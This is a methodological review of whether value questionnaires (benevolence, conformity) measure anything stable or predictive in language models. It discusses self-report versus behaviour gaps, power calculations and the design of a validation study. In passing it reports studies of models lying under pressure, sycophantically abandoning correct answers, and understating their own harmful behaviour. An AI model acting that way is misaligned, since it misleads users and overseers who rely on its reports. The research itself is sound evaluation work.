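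The fixed order of the options is a weakness. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automated check could identify it. A model that favours the second position would get a higher score under every role, topic and language, so its rank would look stable because of that preference rather than its values. The team found no substantial order effect in a pilot but didn't record its size or which models it covered. *STONIC* found position biases in all 18 models it could test, in differing directions, so W could be too high here.

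### English and Russian

The eleven models ranked in much the same order in Russian, with average correlations of 0.90 on the emancipative axis and 0.79 on the secular one. Scores shifted by only about 0.03 on average, and DeepSeek's shifted most, by 0.07, but ten of the eleven models moved in the emancipative direction.

The statistical significance of these shifts depends on what counts as an observation. When the researchers treated the roughly 3,200 answers per model and axis as independent, 11 of the 22 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests. When they treated each of the 112 scenarios as one observation, no comparison was significant. The second result is more reliable because the repeated answers at temperature 0 were almost identical.

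An earlier study by Didenko and others found that changing the language often made more difference than changing the model. It tested six models in five languages, using short attitude questions based on a different theory of culture. The team thinks detailed scenarios made GYROval less sensitive to language, but the two studies also differed in their models, languages and theory.

GYROval gave all the models the same prompt template, so it didn't test whether wording affects their scores. Didenko and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues as evidence that wording could matter. In that study of 25 benchmark tasks, Kendall's W, which measured how well model rankings agreed across prompt templates, was below 0.55 for ten of the tasks. All 25 test abilities rather than values.

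### Which comparisons survive which changes

This table combines results from GYROval, *STONIC* and the test by Kovač and colleagues. The figures are correlations unless marked otherwise, and a dash means none of the three studies reports a result.

| Change | Order of models | Level | Order of values within a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 to 0.99 | No significant shift | – |
| English to Russian | 0.79 to 0.90 | Shifts of about 3% of the scale | – |
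| Topic of the scenarios | 0.41 to 0.59 | Shifts of up to 21% of the scale | Leading value changes |
| Role | 0.35 to 0.65 | Shifts of up to 22% of the scale | – |
| Unrelated conversation | – | – | Up to 0.84 |
| Rating to choice | – | – | 0.73 |
| Rating to free answer | – | – | 0.43 |
| PVQ-40 to free answer | – | – | 0.04 |

The ranking of models is therefore most reliable when only the temperature or the language changes. Score levels are comparable only between models tested on the same scenarios in the same roles. A model's value profile carries over fairly well from ratings to choices, but not from the PVQ-40 questionnaire to the model's own writing.

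The later studies also help explain why Moore and colleagues found more consistency across formats. Moore and colleagues compared stances, which can stay the same when the reasons for them change. For example, a model could oppose euthanasia in both formats but cite security in one and benevolence in the other.

The empty cells in the column for the order of models matter most for claims about benevolence. None of these studies tested whether models keep their order on any of Schwartz's values when the format changes. Hung found that most of the differences between models' preference profiles changed with the instrument, which is a reason to expect that their order on a value would change too. Researchers could check this with the answers *STONIC* collected, by ranking the models on benevolence in each format and calculating W.

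## Whether value scores predict what models do

A model's benevolence score could stay the same through every change of wording, format and language and still fail to predict how the model treats people. Repeatable scores and a clear factor structure only describe how a model answers questions. Training also shapes those answers, and it could teach a model to describe itself as caring without changing the advice it gives. Researchers therefore need to compare the scores with the model's behaviour to find out whether one predicts the other.

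In most studies, "behaviour" means choosing between written options or writing a reply to a user. There is little evidence so far that value scores predict this behaviour. The two dilemmas given to the four chatbots produced 80 answers on the same side, and the ratings in *STONIC* predicted choices among the same responses the models had rated.

### Self-description and rated behaviour in 25 models

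The most thorough test is in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras. Earlier studies had mostly used questionnaires written for people, so their scores might have matched behaviour poorly just because human traits don't suit models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding detail nobody asked for. In 240 of them, a model rated how well a statement described its typical behaviour. The other 60 gave a scenario and four possible responses. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

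A factor analysis of the 240 statements kept 100 of them and produced five factors: responsiveness (adapting to users and engaging with them), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.930 for each factor, and all five reappeared almost unchanged in the second half of the runs, although the overall fit was poor (a CFI of 0.65).

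None of the five is a Schwartz value. Deference partly resembles conformity, and responsiveness includes some warmth, but neither measures how much a model prioritises one goal over another. The results matter here because they test whether models' self-descriptions predict behaviour at all. If anything, this test is easier to pass than one for values, since its items are directly about behaviour.

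To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor, and collected five answers per prompt from each model, for a total of 2,500. Three language models rated the answers on all five factors, but none rated answers from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers, giving 906 ratings. The table shows how the 25 models' scores correlated.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
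|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The models' self-reports correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.51, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's self-report placed it slightly below average in guardedness, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

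Only verbosity came close to agreement, but its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity correlated at just 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

Noisy ratings could be hiding a stronger relationship, because the highest correlation that two imperfect measures can be expected to show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For verbosity, the reliability is 0.31 for people's ratings and 0.994 for self-report, so

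ceiling = √(0.31 × 0.994) = 0.56

corrected correlation = 0.40/0.56 = 0.71

For guardedness, the ceiling is 0.78, and correcting for it only moves the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18. Noise in the ratings therefore can't explain why self-report failed on this trait, the one people rated most reliably.

The corrected figure for verbosity is uncertain because it depends on the true reliability of people's ratings, and it would be 0.57 if that reliability were 0.50. The 0.994 also covers only variation between runs. The models' rankings on the scenario items were unrelated to their rankings on the direct statements, with an average correlation of −0.07 on matching dimensions. The self-reports may therefore be specific to one response format, even if they are repeatable within it.

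The sample of behaviour was also narrow. On the four prompts written to bring out guardedness, the correlation with self-report was +0.35 (interval −0.05 to 0.62), but each model had only six to nine ratings on those prompts. Contreras treats the link as a hypothesis for later studies. Deference, the trait closest to conformity, had the weakest test because every model rejected a deferential description of itself and both people and judges found the trait hard to rate consistently.

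### Model judges as a criterion

Researchers often use language models to grade behaviour because human raters are slow and expensive, but this can mislead. For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Researchers using only the model judges would have concluded that the responsiveness scale predicts behaviour fairly well.

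One possible reason is that models' self-descriptions and their judgements of others both reflect a learnt idea of how a good assistant sounds. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the agreement, since controlling for them raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.67. Part of the gap between judges and people is noise, because people rated only about 12 answers per model while the judges rated 100. Correcting for this raises the correlation for people only to 0.26.

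The evidence for the gap is still weak. The difference between the correlations of 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, without correction for testing five traits. These correlations could also have arisen if all three measures capture a single trait with different amounts of noise.

Model judges may share other biases. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44. A study of benevolence would have a similar problem if its judges mistook encouraging language for kindness.

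### Asking about AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models have any special knowledge of their own behaviour. They ran nine evaluations on 12 model configurations, covering behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. Each model then predicted its own results under different conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, it estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. The correlations are therefore across conditions within a model, whereas Contreras compared models with each other.

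| What the prediction used | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The situation framed as a conflict between the model's stated values | 0.09 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asking about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions helped the models predict their own behaviour, but their predictions were just as accurate when they were asked about AI agents in general. A positive correlation between a model's answers and its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless it is stronger than the correlation from the general question. The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was to lower the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 0.15, which is a reason to be wary of flattering answers to a benevolence questionnaire.

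*AgentHabit* (2026) found something similar when models carry out tasks. It asked 14 models to describe their typical behaviour on 23 points, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's constraints. Their answers only partly matched what they did in the tasks.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Several studies directly compare models' scores on Schwartz's values with the choices they make. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models on 56 narrow values from Schwartz's work, such as being loyal or obedient, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic. The models first rated their agreement with a value in a setting, then chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

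The main measure was an F1 score:

F1 = 2b/(2b + m)

Here b is the number of cases in which a model rejected the value both times, and m is the number in which its two answers disagreed. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score, 0.18, and GPT-4o mini had the highest, 0.56. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's two answers disagreed in 19 per cent of the 7,392 cases and GPT-4o mini's in 15 per cent, a much smaller difference.

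F1 ignores cases in which a model accepted the value both times, and those were the large majority. The published figures imply roughly 155 double rejections for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 740 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo's two answers agreed in 81 per cent of cases, but matching its answers at random would have produced agreement in about 78 per cent, so its stated values barely predicted its choices. GPT-4o mini's answers agreed in 85 per cent of cases, compared with about 71 per cent for random matching, so its stated values predicted its choices moderately well.

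In this test, GPT-4o mini's choices matched its statements well on being helpful and responsible but poorly on being loyal, although Schwartz counts all three as parts of benevolence.

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also found only a weak relationship between models' values and their preferences for actions. Didenko and colleagues put the correlations at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, though some were negative or not statistically significant.

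*Knowing But Not Doing* used real requests for advice from Reddit. Ten models and 47 people chose repeatedly among four courses of action, each written to express a different value. How often they chose the actions expressing each value correlated with their PVQ-40 scores at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between their profiles, so the study provides little evidence about whether a higher benevolence score predicts more benevolent choices. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the people's average. The most likely explanation is that some values lead to better advice in these situations, so a model that chose the most sensible option each time would have much the same profile whatever its own priorities were.

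Kovač and colleagues had models play Tolkien characters who could give a beggar between zero and ten coins. In the models whose characters were most stable, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, as expected, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less. All the correlations were below 0.3.

That correlation is less weak than it looks, because the characters weren't very consistent. Mixtral's rank-order stability was 0.43 for values and 0.31 for donations. If all that instability is noise, the highest correlation to expect between the two is about √(0.43 × 0.31), or 0.37. But these are again characters that one model plays, so the result doesn't show whether the most benevolent of several models is also the most generous.

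### Scales that fit the theory but not the behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores related to each other much as they do in people. The correlation was 0.47 between sexism and racism, 0.43 between respect for authority and benevolent sexism (seeing women as pure but in need of protection), and −0.37 between concern for fairness and hostile sexism.

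The researchers then compared each questionnaire with a practical task:

- For sexism, models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers measured how much the wording followed gender stereotypes.
- For racism, models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in saying they were white or Black. The score was the gap in economic advantage between the recommended areas.
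- For morality, models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a moral principle such as care or authority. Its verdicts matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

The questionnaires predicted behaviour weakly at best. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations. Within model families, larger models often scored better on the racism questionnaire but recommended neighbourhoods less fairly.

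Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't. Benevolence items are less provocative, but the approved answer is just as easy to recognise. The comparison covers only 16 models and one task per questionnaire; another model was excluded because it couldn't follow the task instructions. Even so, the comparison clearly shows that scores can pass a structural test and still fail a behavioural one.

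### Values in 309,815 conversations

Researchers can also measure values without a questionnaire, using what models write to users. Huang (2025) studied an earlier set of conversations and identified 3,307 values, defining a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) built on that list in four steps.

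1. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values by meaning into 339.
2. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, divided equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and among 20 languages.
3. A Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of every conversation.
4. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, the researchers looked for values that tended to appear together and reduced them to four axes.

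The axes run from deference to caution, from warmth to rigour, from depth to brevity, and from candour to execution (producing a polished, confident result). Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference (by 0.14 standard deviations), warmth (0.17) and brevity (0.14). Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution (0.24) and depth (0.23). Opus 4.6 was closer to the average, leaning slightly towards rigour, deference and brevity.

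With about 103,000 conversations per model, the averages are precise, but the differences between them are small. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38 standard deviations apart on the first axis. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Sonnet conversation would be more deferential than a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 one about 61 per cent of the time. Differences between the three models account for only about 3 per cent of the variation on that axis.

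The four axes together capture about 15 per cent of the variation between conversations that remained after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Most of that variation in the values Claude expresses lies outside the axes, though some of it must be labelling error.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, did the labelling. If it detects its own style of warmth more readily than another model's, it would overstate the difference between them. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, which mainly addresses bias between languages. Anthropic also notes that the profiles match what users and its own staff say about the models, which is somewhat reassuring, though the staff's impressions aren't independent evidence. It would also help to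 have people, or a model from another developer, label a sample of the same conversations.

Two of the axes are close to the values of most interest here. Warmth, which includes encouragement and positive framing, resembles benevolence, but the opposite end of its axis is accuracy and rigour, whereas Schwartz's circle places benevolence opposite power and achievement. Candid criticism can also be benevolent without being warm. Benevolence also overlaps with caution, one end of the other axis, because caution includes harm reduction.

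Deference, which includes accommodation and respect for preferences, resembles interpersonal conformity. But conformity also includes avoiding harm, and concern about harm is at the opposite end of this axis from deference. Compliance, another part of conformity, is one of the main values at the brevity end of the third axis. Converting these scores into benevolence or conformity scores would therefore require going back to the 339 labels.

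### The case for questionnaires

Defenders of questionnaires can fairly reply that human values predict behaviour only modestly too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the correlation was 0.41 for people, not much higher than the 0.32 for models. Human studies may also overstate how well people's values predict their behaviour, because some of them measure behaviour by asking people about it. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes one such measure, an 85-item questionnaire on which people report how often they do everyday things.

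Specific questions also predict behaviour better than broad ones. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites an average correlation of about 0.47 between people's intentions and the specific behaviour they intend, well above the figure for broad traits. It also found that models' stated intentions predicted their behaviour in the same session, but there a model can see its earlier answer and may just be staying consistent with it.

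*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem. Models rated their motivation for each task on its own, then in separate sessions chose between two tasks and carried out the one they chose. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher. Self-reports can therefore predict some choices across sessions, at least when both concern the same specific task.

A broad score such as benevolence needs a different kind of test, against behaviour summed over many situations. Suppose the score correlates with each single act at r, and the acts correlate with one another at c. The correlation between the score and the total of k acts is

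r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

If a value score has a correlation of 0.15 with a single act, and acts have an average correlation of 0.10 with each other, the score has a correlation of 0.39 with the average of 20 acts. So a score that hardly predicts whether a model will comfort one particular user could still predict fairly well how supportive the model is overall.

This argument weakens the evidence from studies that use one or two dilemmas. It applies less to Contreras, who averaged each model's answers over many prompts and corrected for the remaining noise, and it can't explain why the correlations for sexism and racism are negative. But those studies sampled few kinds of situation, and none of them measured benevolence itself. The Claude conversations are much more varied and could provide a suitable total, but they cover only three models, which a questionnaire would rank correctly by chance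 one time in six.

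## Sample sizes and steps for a validation study

A study of benevolence in language models needs separate sample sizes for runs, wordings, items, instruments and models, because the number of each limits a different claim. A thousand extra runs would help show that one model's score is repeatable, but would add almost nothing to the evidence that the score predicts behaviour.

| Claim | What the study needs many of | Rough number |
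|---|---|---|
| A model's score is repeatable | Runs of that model | 9 to 24 |
| Two models differ | Wordings and items that both models answer | 16 wordings |
| A profile carries over to other instruments | Instruments | 38 in Hung's data |
| The items share a factor | Independent models | Under 100 to over 500 |
| The score predicts behaviour | Independent models, each with many rated answers | 29 to 85 |

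The number of runs and wordings needed depends on how noisy the scores are. Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs, or continuing until the 95 per cent interval for the mean narrows to ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of s across runs, reaching that interval takes about (1.96s/0.2)² runs, which is 9 when s is 0.3 and 24 when s is 0.5.

Wordings usually matter more when the claim is that two models differ. If the true gap is 0.3 points but varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.4, a study needs about 16 wordings for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, even with unlimited runs of each. Many published comparisons probably fall short in this way. On the four sets of test questions that Anand examined, the smallest difference the graders could reliably detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, while the median improvement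 in a sample of published papers was 0.28.

### How many models a correlation needs

The chance that a study detects an effect of a given size is its *power*, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For a correlation r, the calculation uses Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Across repeated studies with n independent models, z is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For significance at the 5 per cent level, the observed z has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true z has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. So z√(n − 3) must equal 2.80, which gives

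n = (2.80/z)² + 3

Detecting a correlation of 0.3, which has a z of 0.310, requires about 85 models. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 requires 47, and one of 0.5 requires 29. With 25 models, a study has 80 per cent power only for correlations of about 0.53 or more.

Noisy measurement increases the number of models needed. If the true correlation is 0.5, but the reliability is 0.9 for the value score and 0.5 for the behaviour ratings, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.34. The study then needs 68 models instead of 29.

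A validation study also needs more models when some of them are related, though the increase is smaller than the design effect for an average would suggest. If each family has m models, and models in the same family correlate at ρ₁ on the score and ρ₂ on the behaviour, the required number of models grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂. The two correlations multiply because related models distort the result only if they resemble each other on both measures. With families of three and correlations of 0.5 on each measure, the factor is 1.5, so detecting a correlation of 0.4 between score and behaviour takes about 70 models instead of 47.

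### What simulations say about factor models

Textbooks on factor analysis recommend minimum samples ranging from 100 respondents to 500 or more, and from three to ten respondents per item. In *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (1999) tested such rules by drawing samples from artificial populations with known factors. They found that the sample size needed depends on how many items each factor has and on the items' *communalities*, the share of each item's variance that the factors explain, so no fixed minimum works.

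This table gives the percentage of simulated samples that converged without impossible values.

| Structure | Low communalities, n = 60 | Low, n = 200 | High communalities, n = 60 | High, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 factors, 20 items | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 factors, 10 items | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 factors, 20 items | 4% | 46% | 40% | 92% |

The last two structures both have about three items per factor, so the number of factors also matters. Fitting all 19 of Schwartz's refined values at once to a panel of 60 language models is very unlikely to work, but fitting only benevolence and conformity might.

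When every communality is above about 0.6 and each factor has several items, well under 100 observations can be enough. MacCallum and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 when communalities are around 0.5. When communalities are lower, they recommend well over 100 if each factor has six or seven items, at least 300 if each has three or four, and well over 500 if there are also many factors. Their simulations assumed that the factor model was exactly right, which is never true for a real questionnaire.

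Later simulations gave similar results. *Exploratory Factor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes* (de Winter, Dodou and Wieringa, 2009) found that samples well below 50 can recover factors when loadings are high, factors are few and items are many. Brooks et al. (2023) cite other work that puts the minimum at about 60 in the best conditions, with at least seven items per factor. *Sample Size Requirements for Structural Equation Models* (Wolf, Harrington and colleagues, 2013) found that confirmatory and related models needed 30 to 460 cases, depending on the loadings, the numbers of factors and items, and the amount of missing data.

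Extra runs do help here, because averaging them raises communalities. In the 50-model study described earlier, answers to the same item from two identical requests correlated at 0.55. Suppose a factor explains 70 per cent of the stable part of an item. The communality of a single answer is then 0.70 × 0.55, or 0.39, which is low. Averaging ten runs raises the reliability to 0.92 and the communality to 0.65, which is high. More runs would bring the communality closer to its upper limit of 0.70. Preacher and MacCallum describe a similar combination of few cases and high communalities in behaviour genetics, where a case can be the average of a whole inbred strain.

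Researchers who analyse separate runs instead of averages need methods that account for clustering. Lin puts the minimum for multilevel modelling at about 20 language models. With fewer, researchers should at least check clustered standard errors against corrected versions. With fewer than five, as in the 2023 study of four chatbots, Lin would treat the results as a description of the models tested.

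### A worked study of benevolence and conformity

Suppose a team can test 48 models from 16 developers, three from each. If the models were all unrelated, the study would have 80 per cent power to detect a correlation of about 0.4. If models from the same developer correlate at 0.5 on both measures, the 48 models provide only as much information as about 32 unrelated ones, and the smallest correlation the study can detect with the same power rises to 0.48.

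The team first defines benevolence and conformity for a language model. Schwartz's benevolence concerns people one often meets, so the team has to decide who those people are for a model. They could be the user and the people close to the user. Benevolence would then mean giving weight to their welfare and being dependable towards them, while conformity would mean following rules and avoiding giving offence. Some items should make the two values conflict, for example by asking whether to tell a user that a wedding speech will embarrass the couple.

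Six items each for caring, dependability, rule conformity and interpersonal conformity make 24. Three more for each of the other 15 refined values bring the total to 69 and let the team centre the scores. Lin advises describing concrete situations and not reusing published items word for word, because those items may be in the models' training data.

Next, the team checks that each model can recognise both values in short texts and gives usable answers to at least 80 per cent of items in every format. The team excludes any model that fails either check from the main analysis and reports why. It should also re-examine failures, because the format can cause them. Lin gives the example of GPT-4, which failed a test about social blunders when researchers asked outright whether a speaker had known something, but succeeded when they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or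 had not.

A pilot on about ten other models shows which items produce different answers from different models. In a pilot with 15 systems, Anand kept only the test questions that separated the systems well, and the variance between systems rose from 0.003 to 0.70. Screening a values questionnaire this way risks favoring items that some models treat as inapplicable to an AI, because those items might separate models best. The team should therefore also keep a fixed number of items for each part of the definition.

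In the main study, every model answers every item in three formats: as a rating, as a choice between two responses, and in its own words. Each format has 16 wordings, half with the options reversed, and the team runs each wording three times. That comes to 48 × 69 × 3 × 16 × 3, or about 477,000 answers. This is feasible, since Contreras collected 258,097 for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The team records the exact version of each model and the date, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

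The team then sets aside half of the wordings. It uses the other half to drop weak items and choose the factor model, and looks at the held-out half only after registering the final analysis. Both halves come from the same models, so the team also repeats the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, although the factors were otherwise stable.

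The team uses the held-out averages, with one row per model, to test whether the benevolence items correlate more strongly with each other than random sets of items from the same questionnaire do. It does the same for conformity. It then tests measurement invariance, treating models as the respondents and wordings or formats as the groups. If only the loadings are equal across formats, the team shouldn't compare average scores between them. To compare named models, it also checks whether the gap between them is similar on every item.

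The last step compares the scores with behaviour on 40 everyday prompts that don't resemble the items. People have to provide the main ratings, because model judges may have learned the same standard for how a good assistant sounds as the models they rate. Contreras had a median of 37 human ratings per model, which gave a reliability of 0.47 for responsiveness. A reliability of 0.80 would require about 4.5 times as many ratings, or 167 per model and roughly 8,000 for 48 models. These would cost about $3,300 before fees at the $2.50 Contreras paid for each session of six ratings.

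Raters could also compare two answers instead of scoring one. In Anand's data, where language models judged quality, comparing pairs almost eliminated the graders' disagreements about particular systems, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often. The team would need to check that the method also works when people judge benevolence.

### Deciding in advance what counts as absence

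With so many formats, wordings and items, the team could probably find an analysis to support almost any conclusion, so it should set the rules before seeing the held-out answers. The rules below are possible ones for benevolence, and they would also work for conformity.

| Verdict | The items share a factor | The score predicts behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The average correlation between items beats 95% of random sets, and its 90% interval lies above 0.15 | The 95% interval for the correlation lies above zero |
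| Absent | The items vary, another value shows a factor, and the 90% interval lies below 0.15 | The 90% interval lies between −0.30 and 0.30 |
| Undecided | Anything else, including non-convergence | Anything else |

The study can show that a shared factor is absent much more reliably than it can show that the score doesn't predict behaviour. Twelve benevolence items form 66 pairs. If the items are truly unrelated, the average of those 66 correlations has a standard error of about 0.02 with 48 independent models, so the interval will almost always lie below 0.15.

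The link to behaviour is measured by a single correlation, with a standard error of about 0.15. Even if the true correlation were zero, the study would have only about a one-in-three chance of classifying the link as "absent", and almost no chance if the panel's effective sample size is 32 models. A disappointing result on behaviour would therefore most likely count as "undecided".

A study with more main tests needs more models. Lin recommends naming a few main tests in advance and correcting for their number. Two values and two questions make four tests, and the correction Lin suggests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 at that threshold with 80 per cent power takes 66 models, compared with 47 for a single test. A team with only 48 would do better to name one main test, such as whether benevolence scores predict rated benevolence, and call the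 rest exploratory.

### Where more models could come from

The shortage of independent models tempts researchers to create more respondents. Each way of doing so changes the population that the results describe.

Personas are the cheapest option, but a thousand personas played by one model represent the range of characters that model can play, not the differences between models. They are also poor substitutes for a human sample. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a statistical model fitted to the personas' answers predicted real people's answers worse than guessing the average would. Neither telling the language model to avoid bias nor giving it examples of real people's answers closed the gap.

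Fine-tuned variants are copies of one model that researchers have trained further in different ways. They represent only the results of those training methods on that base model, so a hundred variants of one Llama model still count as one family. But unlike with a panel of finished products, researchers could train some copies to give more caring advice and others more deferential advice, then check whether benevolence scores rise only in the first group and conformity scores only in the second. The training examples mustn't resemble the questionnaire, or the copies will just learn the answers.

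Training checkpoints are copies of one model saved at different stages of its training. They could show when the benevolence items begin to correlate. But neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical, and early ones may not be able to answer a questionnaire at all, so hundreds of checkpoints could provide little more information about differences between models than a few would.

Successive releases of a product reflect one developer's choices over time. Researchers can use them to track change, and a new release is a real test of a factor structure settled before it came out. The releases still share much of their data and training methods, so the analysis should treat them as related models.

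Fine-tuned variants seem the most valuable of these four, because they can show that changing a model's behaviour changes its score. A claim about language models in general still needs models from separate developers, which any of the four can supplement but not replace. To test such a claim, several teams could give the same registered questionnaire to different panels and pool the answers.

### Lin's workflow and framework

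Lin's workflow, the closest published plan, has six stages: define the goal, validate the instrument, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the results, and report them. The first stage sorts studies by what they claim. A model can be a research tool that labels text, a target whose behaviour researchers describe, a simulator of human respondents, or a model of human thinking. The evidence required increases in roughly that order. The worked study treats models as targets, for which Lin requires evidence of reliability, structure, and how the model arrives at its answers.

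Evidence of how models arrive at their answers would improve the worked study. Changing a friend to a stranger in a benevolence item should change the answer, because benevolence concerns people one is close to, but changing the option labels from letters to numbers should not. A model whose answer changes with the labels but not with the stranger is probably not answering on the basis of benevolence. Lin also asks what happens when people use the scores. For example, a clinic might choose a chatbot because of its high benevolence score, so the team should say whether the evidence supports that use.

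Lin gives less guidance on the number of language models. The workflow gives a rough minimum of 20 for multilevel modeling, but it has no target for the number of independent language models and no rule for concluding that a value is absent. Its main example measures how consistently a model refers to itself, using repeated sessions and omega, a reliability statistic related to Cronbach's alpha. If all the sessions come from one model, omega can't show that the items distinguish between models.

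The workflow applies what Lin calls a dual-validity framework, which combines psychometric methods for establishing what a score means with causal inference methods for establishing whether a study can attribute a change to its supposed cause. Studies of language models need both because the same answer is often both a measurement and the outcome of an experiment. If a new prompt raises a benevolence score, the model may have become more benevolent, or the prompt may have changed how the model interprets the items.

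Lin also draws on a strict definition of validity by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which an instrument measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations between questionnaire scores can't establish this alone, which is another reason to include fine-tuned variants.

### Whether to drop human constructs

Some researchers might object that this effort is misplaced, because Schwartz defined benevolence and conformity for people with families, reputations and needs. Models often fail to reproduce the human factor structure, and some respond that items about the self don't apply to an AI. It might be better to observe how models differ and name those differences, as Contreras did with factors such as guardedness and verbosity.

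This objection is strong against using a human questionnaire unchanged, but weaker against the concepts it measures. A poor factor structure may mean that the instrument is wrong for models, and Lin recommends redesigning the instrument before abandoning the construct. One study that Lin cites replaced direct questions with an adapted word association test, and the results correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later wrote. The study tested sentiment, not values, but it shows that changing the method can sometimes recover a link with behaviour.

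New constructs also don't solve the main problem, since even Contreras's model-specific factors barely predicted people's ratings of behaviour. Someone choosing a chatbot for a lonely relative wants to know whether it will treat that person kindly, whichever dimensions best describe how models differ.

Researchers can use the word "benevolence" for a pattern in a model's answers, as Ye and colleagues use such terms, without making a claim about the model's inner life. The greater danger is giving two different things the same name. Lin suggests labelling the behaviour itself first and using the human term only when researchers have shown that the measurements are equivalent. Until then, the score in the worked study might be called "support for the user's welfare", while "benevolence" remains the quality that human raters look for in the answers.

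Researchers could also give the same models both Contreras's items and the redesigned ones, then compare how well each set predicts the human ratings. If the model-specific factors predicted rated kindness better, that would be a good reason to prefer them, even for a user who cares only about kindness.
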